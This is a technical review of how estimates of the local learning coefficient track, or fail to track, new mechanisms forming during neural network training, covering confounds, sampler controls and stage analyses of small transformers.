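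### Structures that leave the LLC unchanged

A new structure doesn't always change the LLC. In regular models, the LLC is d/2 at every minimum, where d is the number of parameters, so a linear regression with two independent inputs has an LLC of 1 whether the true function uses both inputs, one or neither. Networks are singular, but some singular models also have a constant LLC. Skalse's polynomial model, for example, has the same LLC for every polynomial it can compute.

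Two mechanisms in a network will have the same LLC if they are equally complex. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* proves a result that explains why. Small changes to a component's weights change the model's predictions, and the rank is the number of independent effects these changes can have. If the rank is the same at every nearby setting of the weights, the LLC is half the rank. The LLC therefore depends on how many independent ways the weights affect the predictions, not on which predictions they affect.

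Modular addition gives an exact example. Networks that learn to add modulo a prime p represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and Levine notes that these frequencies vary from one random start to the next. Multiplying every number by a constant c turns a network that uses one set of frequencies into one that uses another. Since ca + cb = c(a + b), the relabelled network is just as good at the task. Its loss landscape is the same apart from the order of the weights, so the two networks have exactly the same LLC at corresponding minima. Yet ablating a frequency that only one of them uses would damage that network and not the other.

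Levine's survey lists as an open problem whether the same thing can happen with mechanisms of different kinds. He considers a network that adds modulo an odd number p, with one hidden layer and squared activations. Some of its exact solutions are easy to interpret because each contributing hidden unit carries a single frequency. The problem is to prove or disprove that, in a region around such a solution, every exact solution with the lowest LLC has this form. The smallest interesting case is p = 5 with nine hidden units. A proof would connect the LLC to a mechanism that can be defined without geometry, while a counterexample would be an equally degenerate solution that computes the same sums differently.

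### The same weights on different data

Because the LLC depends on the data distribution, it can change while the weights stay fixed. In the regression y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ plus noise, the LLC is 1 if both inputs vary independently. If x₂ is zero in all the data, b has no effect on the loss and the LLC is 1/2. Nothing inside the model differs between the two cases, so not every change in the LLC reflects new structure, even if structure is defined broadly.

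Wang and Murfet measured this effect in the transformers that classify strings of brackets. They estimated the LLC of 15 trained models on three datasets: the original one, one with added strings that almost nest, and one with added strings whose brackets almost balance. The almost-nested strings substantially raised the estimates for models that had learned the nesting rule but hardly affected those for models that count brackets. The almost-balanced strings lowered the estimates for all the models, especially those that had learned nesting, although they were supposed to raise the estimates for the counting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that these changes to the data may have been too large for their calculation, which assumes very small ones.

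Degeneracy depends on the data distribution as well as the weights. In an ordinary training run the distribution stays the same, so this dependence does not undermine comparisons between checkpoints. It matters when the training mixture changes partway through, as when developers move from general text to fine-tuning. Degeneracy could then jump at the switch before the network has taken a step on the new data. Researchers can separate the effect of the new data from changes in the network by evaluating every checkpoint on one fixed dataset.

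### What the probabilistic claim requires

The claim about probability survives all these counterexamples, because none of them shows how often such cases occur in practice. To state it precisely, divide training runs into intervals. Let C mean that the LLC changed by more than some chosen amount during an interval, and let S mean that a new mechanism formed in it, as judged by interventions. The claim is that

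P(S | C) > P(S),

or, equivalently, that the LLC changes more often in intervals where a mechanism forms than in intervals where none does. Bayes' rule shows how much more often matters:

P(S | C) / P(not S | C) = [P(S) / P(not S)] · [P(C | S) / P(C | not S)].

Inferring a mechanism from a change in the LLC therefore requires knowing how often mechanisms form and how often the LLC changes without one forming. The table uses invented numbers to show how these two rates affect the inference.

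| Intervals with a new mechanism | LLC changes when one forms | LLC changes when none forms | Chance of a new mechanism, given a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 95% | 80% | 20% | 99% |

In the top row, a change in the LLC more than triples the probability of a new mechanism, so the claim is true, but about five in six changes occur without a new mechanism. In the bottom row, nearly every interval with a change contains a new mechanism, but so does nearly every interval without a change, so a researcher could do almost as well by guessing. Large models may resemble the bottom row if, as Murfet expects, they are always learning something. In that case, the claim is more useful for a single component and a single kind of data, where new mechanisms should be rarer.

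Researchers can't estimate these rates if they look inside a network only where the curve bends, because they would never learn how many mechanisms had formed elsewhere. Good evidence would come from interventions at checkpoints chosen without reference to the LLC, including stretches where the curve doesn't bend, and from several training runs, because neighbouring intervals of one run aren't independent. Researchers also have to identify mechanisms without using the geometry, as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* does when it identifies its bracket-matching circuit with interventions alone. Estimation error adds further false alarms, since the estimated LLC can change when the true LLC does not.

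A sudden fall in the loss is also evidence that a new mechanism has formed, because a network usually predicts better once one has, and the loss takes almost no computation to record. Estimating the LLC to detect new mechanisms is therefore worthwhile only if it improves on a prediction made from the loss. The most informative cases are those where the LLC changes while the loss stays flat.

The bracket experiment comes close to such a case, because both rules fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new models on each dataset and scored them on strings where the rules disagree. A score near 1 means nesting, and a score near 0 means counting. Models trained on the original data averaged 0.310. With the almost-nested strings added, the average fell to 0.004, and all 100 models learned to count. With the almost-balanced strings, it rose to 0.497. Both shifts favored the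 rule whose estimated LLC had fallen relative to the other's, even though the almost-balanced strings had not changed the estimates as Wang and Murfet intended.

That is decent evidence that the LLC is linked to the algorithm a network learns, though it rests on only two altered datasets. Wang and Murfet also compared the LLCs of two finished solutions to predict which one training would reach, whereas a researcher reading a training curve has to infer from a change in the LLC that some mechanism, perhaps one nobody has identified yet, has just formed.

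## What else changes the estimate during training

A change in the estimated LLC is good evidence of a new mechanism only if the estimate seldom changes for other reasons. Several ordinary features of training can change it, most of them through the curvature of the loss. At a minimum, a direction with curvature μ contributes

λ̂ = ½·nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, but 1/2 to the true LLC for any μ above zero. When training moves μ across the threshold γ/(nβ), the estimate therefore changes and the LLC does not.

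### Confidence

The LLC estimate can fall during training just because the model becomes more confident in its answer. For example, a model that chooses between two answers might have a single weight, the log-odds of the first answer. If it gives that answer probability p, the KL loss around its own predictions has curvature p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the curvature falls from 0.25 to 0.0099. With nβ = 100 and γ = 10, this lowers the estimate from 0.36 to 0.045, while the true LLC stays at 1/2.

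The curvature falls because a small shift in the log-odds barely changes a probability that is already close to 1. A network computes probabilities from scores called logits. With more than two options, the curvatures in the logits add up to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This total is 0.75 for four equally likely tokens, and 0.06 if one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each.

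Confidence should matter most where a network is nearly always right, as with image classifiers trained to zero loss or refined LLC estimates on very predictable text. It should matter less for a language model, which remains unsure of most next tokens even at the end of training. Hoogland and colleagues trained their regression transformer with squared error, whose curvature doesn't depend on confidence, so confidence cannot explain why the transformer's estimated LLC fell during two stages. Confidence could have contributed to the changes in their language model's estimated LLC.

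*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* expresses the Fisher matrix as a combination of how strongly the weights affect the logits and how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The second factor depends on the model's confidence, but the paper does not measure how much this factor contributes to the changes during training.

One control is to repeat the estimate at a larger nβ. At nβ = 10,000, the two estimates in the example become 0.498 and 0.454, so most of the difference disappears. This works less well in a large network, where a larger nβ also brings new directions above the threshold. In Pythia-1B, the part of the estimate that comes from curvature grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ from 10,000 to a million, without levelling off.

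A more specific control replaces the KL loss with half the squared change in the log-odds. In the example, this makes the curvature 1 and the estimate 0.45 at both checkpoints. The true LLC stays the same because, near any checkpoint, the KL loss lies between two constant multiples of this squared change. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* uses the same fact in its proof. If a fall in the estimate disappears under the new loss, confidence probably caused it.

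### The size of the weights

Smooth changes of coordinates don't affect the LLC, but the Gaussian pull depends on distance in the original weight coordinates. In the toy model y = a·b·x with a true slope of 1, the curvature across the curve ab = 1 is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With nβ and γ both set to 100, the LLC estimates at these points are 0.33 and 0.50, although both points give the same function and have a true LLC of 1/2.

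Training can move a model between such points. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it pushes the model from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), where the sum of squared weights is smallest for the same slope. The estimate falls by a third and the function hardly changes.

Normalisation layers can reverse this effect. They rescale a network's internal activity to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights that feed into one by a constant c leaves the output unchanged. A given change to those weights is then c times smaller relative to them, so the curvature is c² times lower. With nβ = 100 and γ = 10, a direction that starts with curvature 1 contributes 0.45 to the estimate, falling to 0.36 after the weights double and 0.045 after they grow tenfold.

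Under plain SGD, weights before a normalisation layer tend to grow. The loss does not depend on their overall size, so the gradient is at right angles to them, and a step at right angles always makes a vector longer. Growth in these weights lowers the estimate and weight decay raises it, whereas in the toy model weight decay lowered it. Researchers therefore cannot correct for weight size without knowing the architecture.

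Lau and colleagues tested whether their estimator is invariant to one such change of scale. In a small ReLU network, they divided the weights and biases of one layer by a number α and multiplied the next layer's weights by α, which leaves the function unchanged. As α varied over eight orders of magnitude, the estimate stayed the same up to sampling error.

In this test, a single step size for all the weights would have had to be impractically small, so Lau and colleagues scaled the sampler's steps separately for each layer, using the value of α they had chosen. In an ordinary training run nobody knows the equivalent of α, so the sampler would have to estimate the scaling as it runs. The test is good evidence that an estimator with the right correction can be unaffected by this kind of rescaling. It is weaker evidence about curves from plain SGLD, which has no such correction.

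The choice of unit made a large difference in Pythia-1B. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* measured each component's Fisher trace, here half the sum of the curvatures, and measured seven of the components in two units. The fixed unit was the typical size of each weight matrix at the end of training, and the current unit was its typical size at the checkpoint being measured. The table gives the trace for four of the seven at the start and end of training.

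| Component | Fixed units, start → end | Current units, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 0 | 5.89 → 0.19 | 0.36 → 0.19 |
| Attention head 0, layer 0 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.010 → 0.054 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 2.80 → 0.51 | 0.13 → 0.51 |
| Attention head 4, layer 7 | 0.045 → 0.050 | 0.002 → 0.050 |

In fixed units, five of the seven traces fell over training and two stayed nearly level. In current units, six of the seven rose. The paper's preferred units are the fixed ones, because a step of a given length is then the same change in the weights at every checkpoint. Current units suit a researcher who wants to know how far the weights can move relative to their size. Both choices are valid, but anyone who claims that a component became more constrained should check that the claim holds in both.

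The same study found that weight size also accounts for part of an apparent link between estimates and learning. It compared each component's sampled estimate with how accurately a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The median correlation across checkpoints was 0.61 after controlling for training time and the model's loss, and 0.46 after also controlling for the size of the component's weights. With two types of bracket instead of four, the correlation under all three controls was 0.24.

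### The optimiser and its schedule

Two networks can learn the same task and have different estimates because of how they were trained. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed one setting of SGD at a time. The estimated LLC fell when they

- raised the learning rate, from 0.005 to 0.2;
- reduced the batch size, from 1,024 images to 16;
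- raised the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next, from 0 to 0.9;
- strengthened an L2 penalty on the squared size of the weights, from 0 to 0.1.

The first three changes also raised accuracy on new images. Most runs reached zero training loss, so comparing their training losses could not distinguish them. Lau and colleagues conclude that these settings push the network towards simpler solutions. They averaged over five random seeds. They also left the L2 penalty out of the sampled loss, so the penalty's own curvature cannot explain the fourth result.

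They did not look for mechanisms inside these networks, so the results could reflect different solutions or only different conditions for the estimator. In the comparison of batch sizes, some of the difference in the estimates could also come from the number of passes through the 50,000 training images. Every run took 100,000 steps, which is 32 passes with batches of 16 and 2,048 with batches of 1,024.

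Another possible cause is SGD noise. At a constant learning rate, the random choice of batches keeps the weights moving around a minimum, so a checkpoint is usually slightly away from it, and the residual gradient there lowers the estimate. Suppose a direction has curvature 1 and the batches add noise of variance 0.1 to the gradient. With nβ = 100 and γ = 10, the estimate averages 0.19 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.43 at a learning rate of 0.01, although the minimum is the same.

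Smaller batches make the gradient noisier and momentum makes the effective steps longer, so jitter would produce all three of the first results without any change in the solution. Jitter is a weaker explanation for the runs that reached zero training loss, because when a network fits every example almost perfectly, the gradients on individual batches nearly vanish and the jitter shrinks.

The estimate fell under the L2 penalty, which is harder to attribute to a side effect. A penalty that shrinks the weights should make the network less confident, which would raise the estimate. ResNets normally contain normalisation layers, and if these are active during sampling, smaller weights before them would also raise it. But smaller weights can also lower curvature, as they did in the toy model, so weight size remains a possible explanation for the fall until someone repeats the measurement in current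 units.

Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise the local free energy instead of the loss. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits 80 times with each optimiser. The estimates were all on the order of 1,000 and varied little between runs. They were lower with entropy-SGD, as the theory would predict, because it favours degenerate regions. A researcher who changes optimisers partway through a run should therefore expect the estimate to change.

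Learning-rate schedules could matter more in practice, since developers of large models usually lower the learning rate during training. In the example with jitter, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 more than doubles the estimate and slightly lowers the loss. On a training curve, this would look like a small opposing staircase. The ResNet18 experiments suggest that a cut would have the same effect in a real network, but they compare separate runs with different learning rates rather than lowering the rate during a run.

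To test directly whether the learning-rate schedule changes the LLC estimate, a researcher could copy a checkpoint and continue training one copy at the old learning rate and the other at a lower one. If the estimates separate within a few steps and ablations show that the same components have the same functions in both copies, the schedule caused the difference. Averaging the weights over a short stretch of training before estimating the LLC can also reduce jitter.

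### Changes elsewhere in the network

The weights that a refined estimate holds fixed still shape the loss around the component it measures. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* gives a simple model in which the output is s·θ plus unit-variance noise. We can think of θ as a component's only weight, fixed at 1, and s as how strongly later layers use it. The curvature in θ is s², but the LLC is 1/2 for every s above zero.

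With nβ = 100 and γ = 10, the estimate rises from 0.045 at s = 0.1 to 0.45 at s = 1, even though θ stays the same. The effect of setting θ to zero also grows, from a KL divergence of 0.005 to 0.5, so ablation doesn't reveal the problem. Both measurements rise because an existing mechanism has become stronger. To distinguish this from a new mechanism, researchers have to test which variable the component carries at each checkpoint, as well as how much the predictions depend on it.

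The paper measured how much this matters in Pythia-1B, using 33 components and 28 checkpoints. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, it divided the network's weights into three groups:

- the component's own weights;
- upstream weights, meaning the embedding and the layers before the component's layer;
- downstream weights, meaning everything else, including the rest of the component's own layer.

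Each of the three groups can come from the earlier or the later checkpoint, which gives eight networks, six of them hybrids. The paper computed the component's Fisher trace in all eight and credited each group with its Shapley value, the average change in the trace from swapping that group, taken over all orders of swapping. The three values add up exactly to the observed change in the trace between the checkpoints.

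Where the trace changed by more than 5%, downstream weights accounted for 0.44 of the attributed change, upstream weights for 0.35, and the component's own weights for 0.21. The effect of the component's own weights had the same sign as the total change in 49% of cases, no better than chance. For attention heads, downstream weights typically accounted for the largest share. For MLPs, the layers that process each position separately, upstream weights accounted for nearly all of the change.

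The traces rose again late in training because the components' inputs changed. From step 8,000 onwards, upstream changes accounted for a median of 1.08 times the rise. The components' own weights contributed −0.23 times the rise, so on their own they would have lowered the traces.

These shares are approximate because a hybrid of two checkpoints several thousand steps apart is a mismatched network, and its loss differed from the original's by up to 0.2 nats. The test used bracket strings on a single model, and it measured the Fisher trace. The estimate is proportional to that trace only when the sampler's pull outweighs the curvature. Still, if most of the change in a component's trace comes from other parts of the network, a bend in the component's curve does not necessarily mark something new in the component itself.

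The bend may still reflect a new mechanism elsewhere in the network. If a later head learns to use an earlier head's output, a new mechanism has formed, and the earlier head's estimate may rise as a result. The rise then indicates when the mechanism formed but is misleading about where the change happened. Swapping weights between checkpoints can help locate the change, but it cannot show whether the change was a new mechanism or a stronger connection in an old one.

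### A fixed sampler on a changing landscape

For their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler's settings on one run per comparison and applied them to every checkpoint of every other run. They manually removed chains that diverged or gave negative estimates, which they report were rare. Settings that suit one checkpoint can still produce a plausible but wrong estimate at another.

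A step size that was small enough early in training can become too large when the loss grows steeper. In a bowl, SGLD with step size η spreads the samples too widely by a factor of

1/(1 − η(nβμ + γ)/4).

With η = 0.001, nβ = 100 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature 10 contributes 0.66 to the estimate, which is above the theoretical maximum of 1/2. If the curvature doubles to 20, the contribution rises to 1.00, even though the LLC has not changed and an exact sampler would give almost the same value in both cases. The acceptance rate that Lau and colleagues recommend as a diagnostic would fall if the steps became too large, so researchers should record it at every checkpoint, not only during calibration.

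Chains can also be too short for the samples to spread out fully, which takes roughly 1/(η·(nβμ + γ)) steps in a direction with curvature μ. The ResNet18 experiments on the learning rate used chains of 3,000 steps with η = 0.0000002 and γ = 1. If β was 1/log n, as in the paper's algorithm, nβ was about 4,600, and the samples had time to spread out fully only in directions with curvature above about 0.4. With chains of unlimited length, that threshold would have been about 0.0002. Each direction with curvature between these two values contributed to the estimate roughly in proportion to its curvature, so some of the differences between the ResNet18 runs may reflect curvature instead of degeneracy.

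*Bridging Singular Learning Theory* shows how much chain length can affect the estimates. In its sweep over Pythia-1B's components, averages over only the last 60 updates were typically 1.9 times as large as averages over all the updates, excluding the smallest estimates. In about 90% of cases, the loss was still rising within those 60 updates. But the ranking of components at a given checkpoint hardly changed (median correlation 0.994), so such estimates can support comparisons between components at one checkpoint much better than claims about absolute values.

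Chains are most misleading when they destroy the model's predictions, as the Pythia-1B chains did. If the sampled loss is close to that of a random guess at every checkpoint, the estimate varies only with the checkpoint's own loss, and its curve is the loss curve turned upside down. Such a curve rises whenever the model learns anything, so it will seem to track new mechanisms while giving almost no information beyond the loss. For the full model, sampled with nβ = 1.77, the correlation between the estimate and the negative of the loss was 0.99 across the 154 checkpoints. It was much weaker after step 2,000, when the loss was changing less.

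### Controls

Researchers can record the loss, the gradient, the learning rate and the size of the weights at every checkpoint with very little computation. Comparing the LLC curve with those curves should rule out some explanations before anyone looks for a mechanism.

Plotting ordinary measures of curvature also helps. When Hoogland and colleagues did this for their regression transformer, statistics of the Hessian did not show the clear stage boundaries that the estimated LLC did. This is evidence that total curvature does not explain the whole LLC curve. It doesn't exclude the causes described here, because the steepest directions dominate the sum of curvatures, but each of them adds at most about one half to the LLC estimate, which can also respond to changes in shallower directions.

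| Cause | Signature | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Growing confidence | The estimate falls as the probabilities of correct answers approach 1 | Use the squared change in log-odds as the loss |
| Weight growth, weight decay or normalisation | The estimate follows the size of the weights | Repeat in units of the current weight size |
| SGD jitter or a new learning rate | The estimate shifts within a few steps of a change in the schedule | Branch the run at two learning rates, or average the weights over a short stretch |
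| Changes elsewhere in the network | A component's estimate changes although its own weights hardly do | Swap upstream, own and downstream weights between checkpoints |
| An existing mechanism growing stronger | The estimate and the effect of ablation rise together | Test which variable the component carries at each checkpoint |
| Sampler steps too large | The acceptance rate falls as the estimate rises | Repeat with a smaller step size |
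| Chains too short | The sampled loss is still rising when the chain ends | Lengthen the chain until the loss is flat |
| Chains that leave the neighbourhood | The estimate mirrors the loss curve | Report how far the weights and predictions moved |
| Residual gradient | The estimate is negative, or rises sharply with γ | Record the gradient, or use the KL loss around the checkpoint |
| A new mixture of training data | The estimate jumps when researchers switch the data used to measure it | Evaluate every checkpoint on one fixed dataset |

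## Stages found in small models

Most of the positive evidence for reading mechanisms from LLC curves comes from two small transformers. Hoogland and colleagues trained one on text and the other on synthetic regression problems. They divided each run into stages using only the estimated LLC, then looked for matching changes inside the networks.

The language model has eight attention heads in each of its two layers and no MLPs. It has about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and it trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text.

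The regression network has about 50,000 parameters and trained for 500,000 steps. Each of its input sequences contains up to eight examples of a linear rule

y = t·x + noise,

where x and t are lists of four numbers. The rule t changes with every sequence, so the network has to work it out from the earlier examples in order to predict the next y. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a network learns from its input while its weights stay fixed.

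### Ten stages

In the table, LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear regression network.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in estimated LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | First-layer heads began to attend to the previous token |
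| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | Second-layer induction heads formed |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | It learned to predict zero whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many final-layer weights went to zero |
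| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | The same loss of weights spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The clearest match is at the end of LM1. Around step 900, the language model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible predictions from the current token alone. Until then, zeroing its positional embedding, which encodes word order, had barely changed its loss. From about that step onwards, zeroing the embedding raised the loss by increasing amounts.

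During LM3 and LM4, the model built its induction circuit. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, and a second-layer head uses the result to find where the current token occurred earlier and which token followed it. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into three tokens. After these stages, the model was much better at predicting the later tokens of the name when the name had already appeared in the text.

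The boundary between LM3 and LM4 falls partway through the formation of one circuit. The second-layer heads began reading from first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. When the circuit "formed" therefore depends on whether one looks at the weights, the attention patterns or the predictions. Attention patterns are also weaker evidence than an intervention such as zeroing the positional embedding, because they show which tokens a head attends to but not whether the prediction depends on that attention.

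Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LR5 or LM5, even though LM5 covers two-thirds of the language model's training. The estimated LLC also changed little in both stages. Its rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller than the typical variation of 4.2 between repeated estimates with different random seeds. But the size of a change in the estimate does not reliably indicate its importance, since the estimate moved slightly less in LM3, when the previous-token heads appeared, than in LM5.

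Hoogland and colleagues trained each network from five random starts. All five regression runs had the same five stages. All five language-model runs had LM1 to LM4, although in three of them the curve divided LM5 into two more stages. Because LM3 appeared in every language-model run, its small fall is unlikely to be just noise. However, Hoogland and colleagues say their interpretations of the stages are specific to the main runs, so the repeats support the shape of the curves more than the matches between stages and mechanisms.

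Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model. At step 900, it too had learned to predict from the current token and began to use position, and this step was again a boundary in its LLC curve. But the LLC estimate had already stopped rising at about step 400 and then fallen until step 900. They did not investigate this fall closely, so nobody knows whether a new mechanism accompanied it.

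### How much the boundaries depend on the method

At a peak or trough, the slope of the LLC curve crosses zero, so the boundary is easy to find. Other boundaries are shoulders, where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction. The slope may never reach zero at a shoulder, so Hoogland and colleagues count the curve as a plateau when its slope is within a set threshold of zero, and they place the boundary where the slope is closest to zero.

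The signs in the table show that the language model's boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough, while those at 900 and 17,000 are shoulders. The regression network also has one peak, one trough and two shoulders. The four shoulders, half of all the boundaries, therefore depend on the threshold. They include the one at step 900, where the match with the network's behaviour is clearest.

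The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the choice of a logarithmic time scale. Once researchers fix these settings, they can find the stages automatically. The choice of time scale does not move peaks or troughs, because the slope there is zero on either scale. It can change which shoulders pass the threshold, because the slope against log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the number of steps so far.

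Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent. With a larger vocabulary, each pair of adjacent tokens is rarer, so the model might start learning longer sequences before it has finished learning the common pairs.

In the regression network, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss curve, so a researcher could have found these two without estimating an LLC. The LLC curve adds more for the language model, whose boundaries are not clearly visible in its loss.

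### Curvature and a change that the LLC curve missed

In the regression network only, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC curve with two ordinary measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. These measures showed one of the four stage boundaries. They rose with the estimated LLC early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 they fell while the estimate kept rising. They began rising again at about step 120,000, close to the boundary at 126,000.

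This comparison assumes that the LLC boundaries are correct. The turn in curvature near step 20,000 might also be meaningful if judged against the network's behaviour instead. At about step 23,000, the network stopped improving at refining its estimate of the rule from later examples, but kept improving at finding the rule from the first few. Its response to very large inputs changed at about the same time. Hoogland and colleagues say that this behaviour may reveal additional stages within LR2 and LR3.

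No LLC boundary falls near step 23,000. Curvature may have changed there by coincidence, but the example makes it hard to treat the LLC curve as a complete record of developments. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim it is complete. They expect only large changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus.

### Why the estimate can fall while the network improves

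During LR3 and LR4, the regression network kept improving on typical sequences while its estimated LLC fell by 56. Neither the usual example of the singular learning process nor the standard theory of deep linear networks can account for this, because both describe solutions that become more complex as the loss falls.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that part of the network became unnecessary. Before its final prediction, the network multiplies each of its 64 internal dimensions by a trained weight g and then by a readout weight u. In LR3, most of these weights went to zero, so only a few dimensions still affected the prediction. The weights that write to the other dimensions can then vary without changing the prediction, which would lower the LLC.

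The collapse could also lower the estimate without changing the LLC. The prediction depends on g and u through their product, as in the toy model y = a·b·x, so each pair contributes 1/2 to the LLC whether or not the product is zero, but its contribution to the estimate depends on curvature. Suppose the input to a pair has unit variance and the other weights stay fixed. At the sampler's settings for the regression network, the pair contributes about 0.45 to the estimate if one of its weights is 1 and the other is zero, and about 0.13 if both are zero. If all 64 pairs collapsed from the first case to the second, the estimate would fall by about 21, over a third of the observed fall.

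The learning rate may also have affected the estimate. The regression network's learning rate rose steadily until step 250,000 and then declined. In the earlier example of SGD jitter, a higher learning rate gave a lower estimate. The regression estimate fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000 and then rose slightly, so it turned upward 70,000 steps after the learning rate peaked. The schedule can't explain the whole curve, because the estimate rose by 149 in LR2 while the learning rate was also rising. But the falls in LR3 and LR4 would be better evidence if they persisted at a constant learning rate.

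The language model trained at a constant learning rate, so a learning-rate schedule cannot explain its fall in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest the fall may be related to interactions between attention heads, and leave closer study to future work.

The Bayesian preference for the more degenerate of two equally good solutions might cause such falls. The regression network trained without weight decay or dropout, so no explicit penalty pushed its weights to zero. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled at the less degenerate solution in the first place. They suspect that such falls are possible because SGD differs from Bayesian learning, and they call a full theoretical account an open problem.

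### Whether the matches could be coincidences

Hoogland and colleagues present the stage boundaries first, then report searching for accompanying changes to validate them. If they worked in that order, they did not draw the boundaries to fit the mechanisms, but anyone who searches long enough will find some change during almost any stage.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose ten changes occur in a language model at random times, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000. LM1 and LM2 together cover about two-thirds of this scale, so each would almost always contain at least one change. On average, about four of the five stages would contain one, the same number that Hoogland and colleagues matched.

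LM3 and LM4 are more informative because they are short, covering 4% and 11% of the scale. The chance that both would contain at least one of the ten random changes is about 24%. This is only a rough guide because real changes are not independent, but it suggests that counting stages with a match is a weak test.

A close match in timing is stronger evidence. A change at a random time would have about a 12% chance of falling within 10% of one of the language model's four boundaries. The changes near step 900 fall that close, and they recurred in the one-layer model. But the changes in the bigram score (how closely the model predicts from the current token alone) and in the positional measurement should count as roughly one match. A model that starts to use position will stop predicting from the current token alone, so the two must change together.

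Earlier work on induction heads by Olsson and colleagues had already established what to look for, and Hoogland and colleagues chose the same architecture to allow a comparison, so they did not invent the induction measurements to explain a bend in the curve. But the regression analysis covers many more quantities, from singular values of the embeddings to the entropy of attention patterns, so it was more likely to find a match by chance.

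As a simple control, researchers could shift all the stage boundaries by the same random amount on the logarithmic time scale, repeat this many times, and count how often the shifted boundaries fit the structural measurements as well as the real ones. Hoogland and colleagues report no such test.

They also say that establishing a causal connection between degeneracy and structure remains future work. The work's titles have described this connection differently. The 2024 workshop paper by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, used "reveals", and a later version of the preprint used "drives". The journal version by Hoogland and colleagues uses "and", which fits the evidence better because that evidence is mainly that changes in degeneracy and structure coincide in time.

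### Attention heads with different histories

A curve for the whole network can't show which component changed, so Wang and colleagues applied their refined estimates to each attention head in language models of the same kind.

They also sorted the heads by their behavior at the end of training. Some attended mainly to the previous token or the current one, and two heads in the second layer were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because ablating them mostly damaged the prediction of multigrams. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four here, which may have other tokens in between.

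The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. An automatic clustering method sorted the curves by shape and size into groups that matched the types of head. In the second layer, two of the eight heads are induction heads and the other six are multigram heads. Two heads picked at random from the eight would both be induction heads 1 time in 28. The match is therefore unlikely to be luck, though eight heads is a small sample and the types of heads within one network are not independent.

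Among the second-layer heads, those with higher LLC estimates tended to have memorised more multigrams. Heads that one can describe with a short rule, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated pattern, had lower estimates. One would expect this if the LLC measures how much information a head's weights need to contain.

These results relate the history of a head's curve to its eventual role, and they can hold even if some bends in the curve don't mark new mechanisms. Heads with larger effects on the loss generally have larger estimates, so the clusters might partly separate heads by importance. The ordering by number of multigrams is harder to explain that way, because induction heads are also important to the model yet have low estimates.

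Changing the data gave a more direct test. Wang and colleagues expected induction patterns to be common in computer code, because variable names and syntax repeat, and many ordinary multigrams to be rare. They therefore correctly predicted that measuring on code would raise the estimates for induction heads and lower them for multigram heads.

The measurement also distinguished the two induction heads. Their estimates on general text were almost the same at the end of training, but one head had a clearly higher estimate on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and examined the predictions that worsened most. These predictions involved punctuation and special characters more often for the head with the higher estimate on code.

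The ablations support the inference, although ablation and the refined estimate are related methods. Both damage or perturb a head and measure the effect on the loss, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between unrelated measurements. The refined estimate was useful here for deciding which heads to compare and on what text.

### A circuit for nested brackets

The best example of an estimate leading to a mechanism is what Wang and colleagues call the multigram circuit. A two-layer model can predict some sequences with attention heads that work alone, but others may require heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues expected the heads to begin working together around LM3, when the two-layer model's behaviour starts to differ from a one-layer model's.

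To look for it, they computed the estimates on text generated by a one-layer language model. This text contains the simple multigrams that a single layer can predict, so an estimate on it measures how much those patterns constrain a head. Early in training, each head's estimate on this text was similar to its estimate on ordinary text. From about LM3 onwards, the estimates on the simpler text fell relative to those on ordinary text.

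Some of the largest falls were in heads that had taken on other roles, such as induction. The first layer's multigram heads also had some of the largest falls, which was surprising because ablations showed that they mainly helped to predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were losing simple patterns and starting to pass information to the second layer.

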